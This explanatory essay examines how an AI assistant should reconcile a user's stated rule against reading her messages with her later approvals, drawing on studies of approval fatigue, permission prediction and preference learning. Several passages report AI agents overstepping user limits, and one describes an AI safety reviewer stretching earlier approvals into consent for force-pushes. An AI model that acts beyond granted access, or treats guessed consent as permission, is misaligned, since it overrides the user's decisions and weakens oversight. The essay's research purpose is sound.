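Yan at first assigned people to the three groups at random. The rule-setting group was too small, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone, and they made up 19 of its 35 members. These later recruits could have differed from the people assigned at random, but the gap was even larger without them. In the original random sample, the rule-setters blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, and 19 points less than people with model review.

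The comparison with model review is less certain than the one with approving each action. A study that makes several comparisons is more likely to find a difference by chance, so researchers apply a stricter test to each. The difference from approving each action passed the stricter test, but the difference from model review narrowly failed it.

The three designs also differed in several ways, including when people made decisions, how many prompts they saw and how broad each decision was, so the study can't show that writing rules makes people less careful. More precise rules might have worked better. The study was also a simulation that lasted a few minutes, with no real money or messages at stake.

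The 40% is also hard to interpret, because Yan judged overreach by the original task, but a person who presses Allow authorizes the action at that moment. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the call, as did all 31 rule-setters who saw the prompt. Most of them probably thought it was a good idea. A low blocking rate therefore partly reflects people's acceptance of useful extras. It indicates poor protection only to the extent that they approved actions without thinking or would have objected on reflection.

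### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts can become so frequent that people stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

Most commands are routine, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. An approval rate of 97% therefore does not prove inattention. The two rates are also not directly comparable, since someone can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Still, the contrast shows that users are willing to refuse Claude when they engage with what it proposes.

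Anthropic tested this more directly by having 1,053 paid testers do programming work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. People who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline.

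These figures on approvals may well be accurate, but Anthropic had an interest in publishing them. It did so when it announced that model review would become the default in Claude Code, and it reported that its own reviewer had blocked 89% of the same commands. Model review also lets Claude work longer without interruption, which benefits Anthropic because it sells Claude's work.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of software practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. Fewer than half said they read requests carefully. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work and didn't read anything. These are self-reports, so they probably understate the problem.

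Attention also varies with the request. In the same survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so for unexpected requests. A program that learns from approvals should therefore give more weight to those given attentively, because they reveal more about a person's wishes.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem gets worse with use. The user has to supervise the agent while trying to finish a task, and the more the agent does, the less the user knows about the situation when a decision requires judgment. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor oversight could reinforce itself, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. If that feedback included the owner's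 late-evening approval, a future assistant might learn that such readings are welcome. Their position paper relies on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation.

Fatigue can affect the rules people write as well as how they answer individual prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Yan's participants, who set their rules before seeing any prompts, chose "allow" only 7% of the time. They were different people with different tasks, but the timing of their rules may also matter. Someone who states a rule to stop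 the prompts may have thought about it no more carefully than about the clicks it replaces.

Standing rules can have serious consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files and finds that weaknesses in how users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Wang and colleagues point out that every click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and current products have no systematic way to narrow it again.

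### What the prompt shows

Yan's participants refused 60% of overreaching actions when asked to approve each action, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The number and wording of the prompts may explain some of this difference. Yan described each action in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", whereas programmers usually see a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so someone who approves it has not necessarily accepted what the code does.

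Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of a prompt matters. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is the right recipient, but the file contains the individual invoice entries. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of which would have broken a restriction like this one. The researchers gave each volunteer one of four kinds of prompt:

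| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

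People approved clearly fewer requests that broke the restriction when they had more information. Spelling out the combined effect seemed to help further, but that difference could be due to chance. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had only 20 unpaid volunteers per group and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of such requests.

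If a person's answer depends this much on the prompt, an approval is hard to interpret without knowing what the person saw. The owner's approval would have been good evidence that she wanted to make an exception if her assistant had asked, "You told me never to read your private messages. May I read the one from your friend to find the door code?" If the prompt said only "Allow access to messages?", she may not have been thinking about her rule. The experiment supports reminding her of the rule, but it added the restriction and the log together, so it cannot show how much the reminder alone would help.

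### Predicting permissions

If people tire of prompts, a program could learn from some of their decisions and predict the rest. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, with the 203 Americans who had set permissions for an imaginary assistant. Participants decided which data the assistant could share with tools such as a travel booking service or a bank. They could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

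A language model predicted each participant's decisions from their earlier decisions, age, education, and attitudes to privacy and AI, along with guesses based on participants who had answered similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% without the participant's earlier decisions and rose to 77.7% with decisions about one to four requests.

Of the 7,563 decisions that Wu and colleagues used to score the program, 69% were permissions. A program that always answered "share" would therefore have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the language model without the person's history, but it would also have shared everything people wanted to keep private. Wrongly sharing is the more harmful kind of mistake, and giving the language model the history reduced it from 31% to 15% of what people had refused to share.

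When the full program predicted "share", the person had refused about 7% of the time. If crossing a boundary is fifty times as bad as an interruption, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of an objection is above 2%, so a typical prediction of "share" is not reliable enough to act on. Using only the most confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4% but left 74% of the cases for the person to decide.

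The program also did worst on some of the data people care about most. It was right every time about hobbies and interests but only 59% of the time about payment details. In most of its mistakes about payment details, it withheld something the person would have shared.

Wu and colleagues calculated the 85.1% accuracy using only the decisions in which a participant had answered "always" or "never". On average, people chose "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11%. In the remaining cases, more than half, they wanted the assistant to ask again. Like Yan's participants, many of these people preferred to keep the decision open. The program could only predict sharing or not sharing, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it could recognize when someone wants to be asked.

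A program that correctly predicts people's answers may also repeat their mistakes. The researchers had the assistant request some data it did not need. When participants wrongly believed it needed the data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. The requests were also imaginary, and people may decide differently when their own bank details are at stake.

When the program extends someone's "always share" about their taste in films to a new kind of data, it is guessing at a decision the person has not yet made, so its prediction is not permission. Wu and colleagues propose keeping users in control by letting them correct the program and revoke permissions, and by asking them when the program is unsure. Predictions used this way could reduce the number of prompts while leaving the most important decisions to the user.

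### Stretching an approval to a later action

A model that reviews an agent's actions has to decide whether the user has already agreed to them, and it can treat an earlier approval as covering more than it did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test in which such a model let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

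For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history, and the reviewer treated the request as permission. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, but as Anthropic puts it, "one approval isn't a pattern". The company calls such signals "approval-shaped evidence". It tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no solution worth its side effects. Anthropic's self-interest is no reason to doubt this admission, because it makes the company's own product look worse.

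The owner's approvals could mislead a reviewer in the same way. She let the assistant read one message to find a door code and another to check the date of a dinner. Looking through her sister's messages for gift ideas is the same kind of action, but it has a different purpose and involves far more of someone else's conversation. A reviewer that sees only repeated entries of "read messages: approved" could easily conclude that she had consented to this too. That mistake would be less likely if the assistant recorded which message each approval covered and why it had asked.

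Two of the 21 proposed systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed build in this mistake by turning a user's decisions into lasting rules that the user can't prevent or reverse. Michael and Roesner object to the assumption that a single decision applies in all future circumstances. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Commercial agents generally did better, but not always. When Michael and Roesner gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, they found no way within the app to withdraw that access from the session.

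Claude Code also offers a much stricter rule, called "hard deny". Its reviewer must block anything the rule covers, even when the user asks for it. To go ahead, the user has to switch to another mode or run the command personally. If the owner's assistant had enforced her "never" this way, it would not have read any of her messages, however many times she pressed Allow. Standing outside her friend's door, she would have had to change the setting or look up the code herself.

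## Combining statements and behavior in one estimate

An assistant can treat its owner's rule and her approvals as two pieces of evidence about the same question, namely whether she minds if it reads her messages. Let $b$ be the hypothesis that she has a boundary against this, $D$ the record of what she did, and $s$ what she said. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(b\mid D,s)\propto P(b)\,P(D\mid b)\,P(s\mid b)$$

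The first factor, the prior, is how likely the boundary seemed before any evidence. The other two, the likelihoods, are how probable her behavior and her statement would be if she had the boundary. The assistant makes the same calculation for the hypothesis that she has no boundary and compares the two results.

### The owner's case in numbers

Suppose the two hypotheses seem equally likely at first, and the owner is nine times as likely to say "Never read my private messages" if she has the boundary as if she doesn't. After she says it, the odds that she has the boundary are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

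She then approves three requests. If she considers each one carefully, she might approve 10% of such requests if she has the boundary and 95% if she doesn't. The odds become

$$9\times\left(\frac{0.10}{0.95}\right)^3\approx 0.01$$

so the chance of a boundary falls to about 1%.

Now suppose she barely looks at the prompts. For illustration, take two rates from Claude Code, where testers approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands and users approve 97% of prompts overall. If these were her approval rates with and without the boundary, the odds would be

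$$9\times\left(\frac{0.864}{0.97}\right)^3\approx 6.4$$

and the chance of a boundary would still be about 86%. Her words and her clicks are the same in both cases. With the earlier 2% threshold for asking, the assistant would go ahead in the first case and ask in the second, purely because of what it assumed about her attention.

One careful approval slightly more than cancels out her statement, but it would take 19 inattentive approvals to do the same. Even the inattentive owner refuses 13.6% of requests if she has the boundary and only 3% if she doesn't, so one refusal multiplies the odds that she has it by about 4.5 and outweighs about 13 of her approvals. A program that gives approvals and refusals equal weight would therefore make too little use of refusals, its best evidence.

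### When pieces of evidence share a cause

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether the boundary exists, the owner's statement doesn't help predict her answers to prompts, and one answer doesn't help predict the next. If she wrote her rule and refused a request on the day she read about a data leak, the news may have influenced both, and the formula would count its effect twice.

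Approvals can share a cause too, since someone who presses Allow without reading will probably do it again. Suppose the assistant thinks the owner is equally likely to be careful or inattentive:

| Assumption about her attention | Chance of a boundary after three approvals |
|---|---|
| Always careful | 1% |
| Always inattentive | 86% |
| Either careful all three times or inattentive all three times | 77% |
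| Careful or inattentive at random each time | 53% |

The last two rows use the same average approval rates. A program that multiplied those averages would get 53%, but the correct figure is 77% if her attention is a lasting habit.

There is some evidence that people approve more easily over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. Reviewers of the agent Copilot came to approve 9.1 percentage points more of its changes over time. Among reviewers who dealt with several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for three agents, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. This suggests that the reviewers changed, but all three agents may also have improved, and the sample was too small to separate the two explanations. If people do approve more easily over time, an assistant should give an owner's tenth approval less weight than her first.

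### Feedback as a choice between options

The approval rates in the example were assumptions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to derive such likelihoods. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal C$, and assume that people tend to choose what serves them best:

$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal C)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

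Here $r$ scores everything the person cares about, so a boundary appears in it as a large penalty rather than as a separate cap. The grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to the behavior it would lead to. For an approval prompt, it maps Allow to reading the message and Deny to leaving it alone. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero she picks at random, and when it is large she almost never makes a mistake.

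The options a person chooses from can be implicit. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it continue, so the robot should infer that it was about to do something bad. A statement is also a choice among things the person could have said. If someone tells a robot "Do not go into the water", the robot could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay still. Similarly, the owner could have said "Ask before reading my private messages", so her choice of "never" is evidence that she wanted something stricter.

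The assistant combines several kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, each with its own $\beta$. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same formula to six kinds, including ratings, corrections and descriptions. An assistant can also use the formula to work out which kind of question would be most informative. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful at first, and comparisons between two options were better for settling the remaining details.

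But the formula cannot represent the inattentive owner. If she would rather deny a request, it predicts that she will press Allow less than half the time. Lowering $\beta$ moves that rate toward 50% but never past it, so no positive $\beta$ gives 86.4%. The designer would have to add a reward for getting rid of the prompt. Jeon and colleagues mention a similar idea, that their model could take a person's own effort into account.

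*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports simulations and a user study in which overestimating people's rationality, by setting $\beta$ too high, made the inferred rewards much worse. Estimating $\beta$ from data for each kind of feedback helped, even when people's errors were systematic and the formula described them poorly. So an assistant should try to measure how attentively its owner answers prompts. One way is to slip a dangerous command in among the ordinary ones, as in the Anthropic test.

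Independence can also fail when people choose how to give feedback. The owner could have deleted her rule, but she left it in place and approved requests one at a time. Perhaps she wants to keep the rule and make exceptions, or she never thought of the settings page. Jeon and colleagues simulated a similar choice, in which a person could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. The robot learned more when it also used the person's choice of one method over the other as evidence of what the person wanted. But when the simulated person picked a method at random, doing so made the robot's conclusions considerably worse.

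### Stated objectives as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to objectives that a designer writes down. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on dirt and grass but forgets that the robot might encounter lava. A robot that takes her reward function as a complete definition of what she wants may drive into the lava.

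Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the written function $\tilde r$ as evidence about the true one, $r^*$. They assume that a designer tends to write functions that lead to good results in the environment she has in mind:

$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb E[r^*(\xi)]}$$

where $\xi$ is the robot's behavior when it follows $\tilde r$ in that environment. With no lava in Alice's environment, a function that penalizes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behavior, so her choice between them is no evidence about lava. The robot therefore keeps both possibilities open. It then plans for the worst plausible case, which means going around the lava.

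One of their approximations treats a statement as a number of demonstrations, so words and behavior can be compared directly. The robot acts as if it had seen $\beta$ demonstrations of the behavior that the designer's written function produces in the familiar environment, and $\beta$ increases with the robot's trust in the designer.

In simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the objective literally. Both did worse when they had to rely on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target. The other robot had to reason from terrain the classifier had already sorted, which made it harder to work out what was uncertain. The method also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask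 the designer about such cases. They did not test the method with human designers, whose mistakes may be less random than the formula assumes.

The owner also wrote her rule with certain situations in mind. If she never thought of the email backup of her messages, its absence from her rule is no evidence that the assistant may open it. Planning for the worst case would keep the assistant from opening it. Such planning would help less if she were unconscious in a hospital, because either reading her messages or leaving them alone could be the worse mistake.

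### Conflicts that show the model is wrong

Bayes' rule can produce a meaningless result when two sources strongly contradict each other. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A program that learns from her statements may assign a high probability to her preferring toast, while one that learns from her choices assigns a high probability to cake. At least one of the programs relies on a bad assumption. Multiplying the likelihoods is then unreliable, because every hypothesis makes the data from one source extremely improbable.

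Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the assistant become less certain when a person's statements and behavior conflict. Suppose a traveler says she wants the shortest flight but usually books cheap ones. The available flights cost 1, 2, 6 and 9 dollars, and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours. If an hour matters nine times as much to her as a dollar, the 9-dollar flight is best. If a dollar matters nine times as much as an hour, the 1-dollar flight is best. A program that valued them equally would book the 2-dollar flight, which neither source recommends. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to consider the whole range of trade-offs, under which any of the four flights could be best, and ask her before booking. Where both sources lead to the same behavior, the assistant can usually go ahead without asking. But both sources may be wrong even when they agree, and the more the assistant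 relies on their agreement, the less likely it is to notice the mistake.

The owner's example may contain a bad assumption of this kind, because it considered only two hypotheses. Suppose there is a third: she minds if the assistant browses her conversations but not if it looks up a single fact. Suppose also that all three hypotheses seem equally likely at first, that she would be as likely to state her rule with this narrower boundary as with a complete ban, and that all three approvals were careful and concerned single facts:

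| Hypothesis | Relative likelihood of the statement | Likelihood of three approvals | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | 9 | $0.10^3=0.001$ | 0.1% |
| Ban on browsing only | 9 | $0.95^3\approx 0.857$ | 89.9% |
| No boundary | 1 | $0.95^3\approx 0.857$ | 10.0% |

The approvals still make a complete ban very unlikely, but there is now a 90% chance that she would mind the assistant going through her sister's messages for gift ideas. The 1% in the first calculation depended on leaving out this hypothesis, so even knowing exactly how attentive she was would not have made it reliable.

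### Principles extracted from choices

Someone has to supply the missing hypotheses, and a language model can suggest them from a person's choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse Constitutional AI by starting with people's choices between pairs of answers and looking for principles that would explain them:

1. A language model sees two answers and the person's choice, and proposes several principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
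2. The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group.
3. A model applies each principle to all the pairs, and the program counts how often the principle predicts the person's choice.
4. The program keeps the principles with the best record.

To check that the principles carried real information, they reversed people's judgments on 648 pairs. A model without principles agreed with 34% of the reversed choices. Given principles learned from half of the pairs, it agreed with 61% of the reversed choices in the other half. They also wrote short constitutions for two people, based on 9 and 12 choices respectively. Each constitution improved predictions for its own person and worked poorly for the other, but there were too few choices to test either one on new data.

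Some of the principles would probably surprise the people who made the choices. In a large public collection of comparisons, for example, preferring the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57% of the choices it applied to. Few people would endorse that rule, and seeing it in words lets them reject it. Findeis and colleagues stress that such principles are only correlated with people's choices, and that several lists may fit equally well. The owner's approvals, for instance, fit both "the assistant may look up single facts" and "the assistant may read whatever it asks to read", and she could easily say which is closer.

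Even a list that she accepts may not settle what the assistant will do. A list of principles usually omits which one wins in a conflict, so the model or voting rule that applies the list has to settle that. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied the same principles in two ways: a language model read the whole list and decided, or each principle cast a vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed on only 73% of choices, compared with 50% by chance. Different models also disagreed about which answer a given principle favored. Clifford and colleagues then discarded weak principles early and rewrote borderline ones using examples where those principles had failed. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78%, but the language model's accuracy in predicting people's choices rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

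Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested what happens when people correct such inferences themselves. About 900 people made 20 choices each, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between movies. After each choice, some of them saw what the program had inferred, for example that they like emotional depth in a movie. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength. The program then looked for preferences $\theta$ that minimized

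$$\text{misfit to the choices}+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

plus a small penalty on extreme values, where $\bar\theta$ summarizes the person's corrections and $\mu$ sets how much the program trusts them. This is a form of Bayes' rule, with the corrections as the prior and the choices as the behavioral data.

| Type of correction | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas | Change in accuracy, movies |
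|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (could be chance) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The corrections helped most after only a few choices, and less as choices accumulated. Wojtowicz and colleagues gave the corrections too much weight during the experiment. The figures in the table come from a later analysis that estimated $\mu$ from other participants' data and nearly always gave the corrections less weight.

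Participants preferred the corrected summaries in every group, even the one where the corrections did not improve accuracy. A person's approval of a summary is therefore weak evidence that it predicts her behavior. But the researchers measured accuracy by people's choices, so a summary could score poorly and still describe what someone would endorse on reflection.

### Interviews about edge cases

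A language model can also ask about cases that have not come up yet. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 interviewed people about which articles they would read, about email addresses, and about stealing bread. It invented cases for people to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. Unlike a fixed questionnaire, it could build on earlier answers.

GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgments of new cases. Interviews led to better predictions than people's own written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, though the difference for the questions about bread could be due to chance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so. With only 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, the study provides little evidence about which style of interview is best.

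Invented cases matter most for prohibitions, because people seldom think of a ban until someone proposes the forbidden action. The assistant could ask its owner, "May I read your sister's messages to find out what she would like for her birthday?" before it has any reason to read them. The owner would then decide without a deadline or a series of other prompts, although her answer would be hypothetical.

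She may not have an answer yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that an agent should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. In its shopping test, the researchers tell the agent that some people already have a settled preference, while others can form one only by seeing examples. The agent can ask up to 20 questions and show up to 10 products. An example can help the owner decide what she thinks about gift hints, but it can also influence her decision. Li and colleagues looked for this influence by comparing the later judgments of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had only written a description. They found no sign of it, but GPT-4 did not try to persuade anyone in the interviews.

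### Instructions and examples together

Combining two sources helps most when they leave different questions open. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if each source rules out possibilities that the other allows, the two together leave less uncertainty than either alone. It also warns that most of the sources it analyzes have similar gaps when the environment stays the same. Ten more approvals to look up a door code would reveal little about browsing, but one request in a new situation might reveal more.

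Language and demonstrations often leave out different information. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses each to clarify the other when a robot learns a task. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from my laptop", a language model works out which features of the scene matter. The training then penalizes any reward function that depends on other features, which rules out many that fit the demonstrations only by coincidence. When the instruction is ambiguous, the language model uses the demonstrations to make it more specific.

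In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) taught a robot prohibitions through both stated rules and examples. The robot stores rules such as "do not throw away an object if anyone owns it". People can state a rule directly, or they can give an example by permitting or forbidding an action on a particular object. From the examples, the robot looks for a general rule that covers the forbidden cases but not the permitted ones. When someone states a rule, it looks for a narrower version that fits the exceptions it already knows. It never widens a stated rule, because someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while she is using it, but probably doesn't mean everyone's belongings.

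With this method, the assistant could narrow its owner's rule to allow looking up a door code. It could also choose the wrong exception, such as all messages from the friend who sent the code. If the owner approved something carelessly, she could create an exception she never wanted.

Tan and colleagues tested how well the robot learned three rules from examples in a simulation with 20 blocks. If it knew who owned each block, its rules were right 94.5% of the time after examples for half of the blocks, and 78.7% after examples for a quarter. It would have been right 58.3% of the time if it had assumed that everything was allowed. In another test, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and it learned the rules from corrections along the way. It made about 6 mistakes per 20 blocks, compared with 15 if it had assumed that everything was allowed. Some of its mistakes were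 failures to act, but a robot that learns this way may still destroy something before anyone corrects it. None of these tests included stated rules, so they do not show how much combining statements with behavior helps.

A video shows a real robot using both sources. When a man said "No Baxter, that's mine!", the robot learned that he owned the object and that it must not throw the object away because he owned it. It then left alone other objects that it guessed were his. Later, a second man told the robot to throw away an object it believed belonged to the first man, and it refused. When the second man claimed the object as his own and asked again, the robot threw it away. The robot assigned probabilities to its guesses about ownership but did not allow for the chance that a person's claim was false.

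## Which source should prevail when they conflict

When a person's words and conduct disagree, her assistant has to work out which source is better evidence of what she minds, and also what has the authority to decide what the assistant may do. The experiments that compared choices with instructions addressed the question of evidence, and their results varied from task to task. Even a definite answer would not settle the question of authority. A tax adviser may know better than her client which deductions the client would approve, but she still needs the client's signature.

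### How a refusal creates a boundary

An explicit refusal can change what someone is allowed to do even when it reveals little about how the person refusing feels. Suppose a man knows that his neighbor nearly always lends out her ladder. One afternoon, while she is away, he takes it from her open garage and returns it an hour later. Most people would probably forgive him. Now suppose she had told him that morning, "Don't take the ladder today." She gave no reason, and he still thinks it 95% likely that she wouldn't mind. If he takes it anyway, he wrongs her, even if his guess is correct.

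The owner's rule, "Never read my private messages," also works in both ways. It is evidence that she would mind, which is how the Bayesian calculation treated it, and it is a refusal that takes effect because she says it. In the earlier formula for when to ask, $p$ was the chance that an action crosses a boundary. If her boundary depended only on what she would mind, enough careful approvals could push $p$ below any threshold. But while her refusal stands, any action it covers crosses a boundary, however well the assistant can predict her feelings. The assistant may still be uncertain whether the refusal covers this action and whether she has withdrawn it.

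The owner's approvals have authority too, because she permits a specific action each time she presses Allow. Her rule and her approvals are both instructions from her, but the rule is general and each approval covers only one reading of her messages. Her own habits don't have this authority, because reading her messages herself doesn't give anyone else permission to read them.

People often state rules they don't want applied literally, so an assistant should interpret them sensibly, but predicting that someone would allow an exception is not the same as having permission. Suppose a user has told an assistant not to read her private messages. If it decides that "private messages" leaves out delivery notices, it is trying to work out what she forbade. If it decides that she would be happy for it to read her sister's messages, which are plainly private, it is replacing her decision with a guess.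 One check is to imagine explaining the choice to her afterwards. She might readily accept "I took 'private' to mean conversations with people", but if the assistant said "I thought you had probably changed your mind", she could reply that it should have asked.

Emergencies make this harder, because the person may be unable to answer. Doctors can normally treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would agree. But in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 against a doctor who had given blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness. He thought she needed the transfusion to survive, but she was carrying a card that refused blood in that situation. The owner, by contrast, probably did not have a hospital in mind when she wrote her rule, so the assistant can fairly interpret it as allowing a search of her messages for her allergies. If she had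 added "not even in an emergency", the assistant should leave her messages alone.

### Choices, reflection and agreed norms

Some people think the assistant should follow its owner's choices over her stated rules. She has the right to run her own life, and she exercises it mainly by making choices. If she changes her mind, an assistant that holds her to last month's rule gives her past self control over her present one. She also makes each choice knowing details of the case that she could not have known when she wrote the rule.

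But people don't always exercise autonomy when they click. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumption that people's mistakes are random, as Armstrong and Mindermann do. It also argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, a prompt that leaves out the owner's rule may remove one of her reasons for refusing.

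The argument from autonomy also applies only to choices the owner has made. It gives the assistant a reason to respect her decision about the door code, but no reason to read her sister's messages, because she hasn't made a choice about those. A program that acts on a forecast of her choices takes the decision away from her, even if the forecast is right.

Others would give priority to what people say on reflection. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship toward them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The crew respect his wishes by following that order when he begs. Someone who asks a friend to hold on to her cigarettes is making the same kind of request.

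Reflection can go wrong too. The owner wrote her rule before she had used the assistant, and may have been imagining it idly reading through her conversations. Somebody also has to decide which of her statements and choices count as reflective. If the assistant decides, it can dismiss any choice it disagrees with as an impulse. Odysseus avoided this problem by saying in advance that his later orders would not count. It is unclear whether the owner meant her "never" to bind her in this way. A person who wants to bind herself needs a way to say so, such as Claude Code's "hard deny" rules, which block an action even when the user asks for it.

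Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should not aim to match its user's preferences at all. Preferences change, and they conflict from one context to another, as the owner's rule and approvals do, so it is unclear what matching them would mean. They would instead have each AI system follow norms suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would try to live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

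People in many jobs already behave somewhat like this. A secretary whose employer has told him not to open her personal letters leaves them sealed, even if he is fairly sure she wouldn't mind, and he doesn't need a theory of her true preferences to do so. Agreed norms can also protect people other than the user. The owner's sister and friends wrote many of the messages, but an assistant that deferred only to the owner's choices or reflections would consider their wishes only if the owner did.

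The main difficulty is that nobody has negotiated these norms yet. One could ask instead what everyone would agree to if they had perfect information and unlimited time to negotiate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) starts from this ideal but says that the terms can seldom be worked out in complex real cases. It proposes approximations that trade some accuracy for less effort, as people seem to do when their decisions affect others. But these approximations are still predictions of what people would agree to, so they fall short of actual agreement, just as a forecast that the owner would press Allow does.

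Agreed norms could also be wrong for a particular owner. Even if everyone else thought assistants should be free to read messages, that would be a poor reason to read hers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and research agenda, not a decisive argument for one thesis. Their proposal is most convincing as an account of how an assistant should treat the limits it is given. A good assistant would surely follow its user's limits on access to her own things, so the norms for assistants would include respecting individual boundaries. Those norms would also have to cover conflicts between what a person says and what she does, for which lawyers already have rules.

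### Written terms and conduct in commercial law

American courts face a similar problem when two businesses have a contract but don't behave as it requires. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted with some variations, deals with this in section 1-303. New York's version appears in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014). It ranks four sources:

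1. Express terms: what the agreement says.
2. Course of performance: how the parties have repeatedly acted under this agreement.
3. Course of dealing: how they acted in earlier transactions with each other.
4. Usage of trade: what people in that business or place regularly do.

A court must first look for a reasonable interpretation that makes all four sources consistent. If there is none, the source higher on the list prevails. Words therefore prevail over conduct, and conduct counts for more the more closely it relates to the agreement in question.

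However, conduct can also show that someone has waived a term, or given up the right to insist on it. Suppose a contract requires delivery on Mondays, but the buyer has accepted Tuesday deliveries for a year. The seller can argue that the buyer waived the Monday requirement, but only if the buyer knew about the Tuesday deliveries and had an opportunity to object. Under section 2-209 of the code, a party can usually withdraw a waiver for the future by giving reasonable notice.

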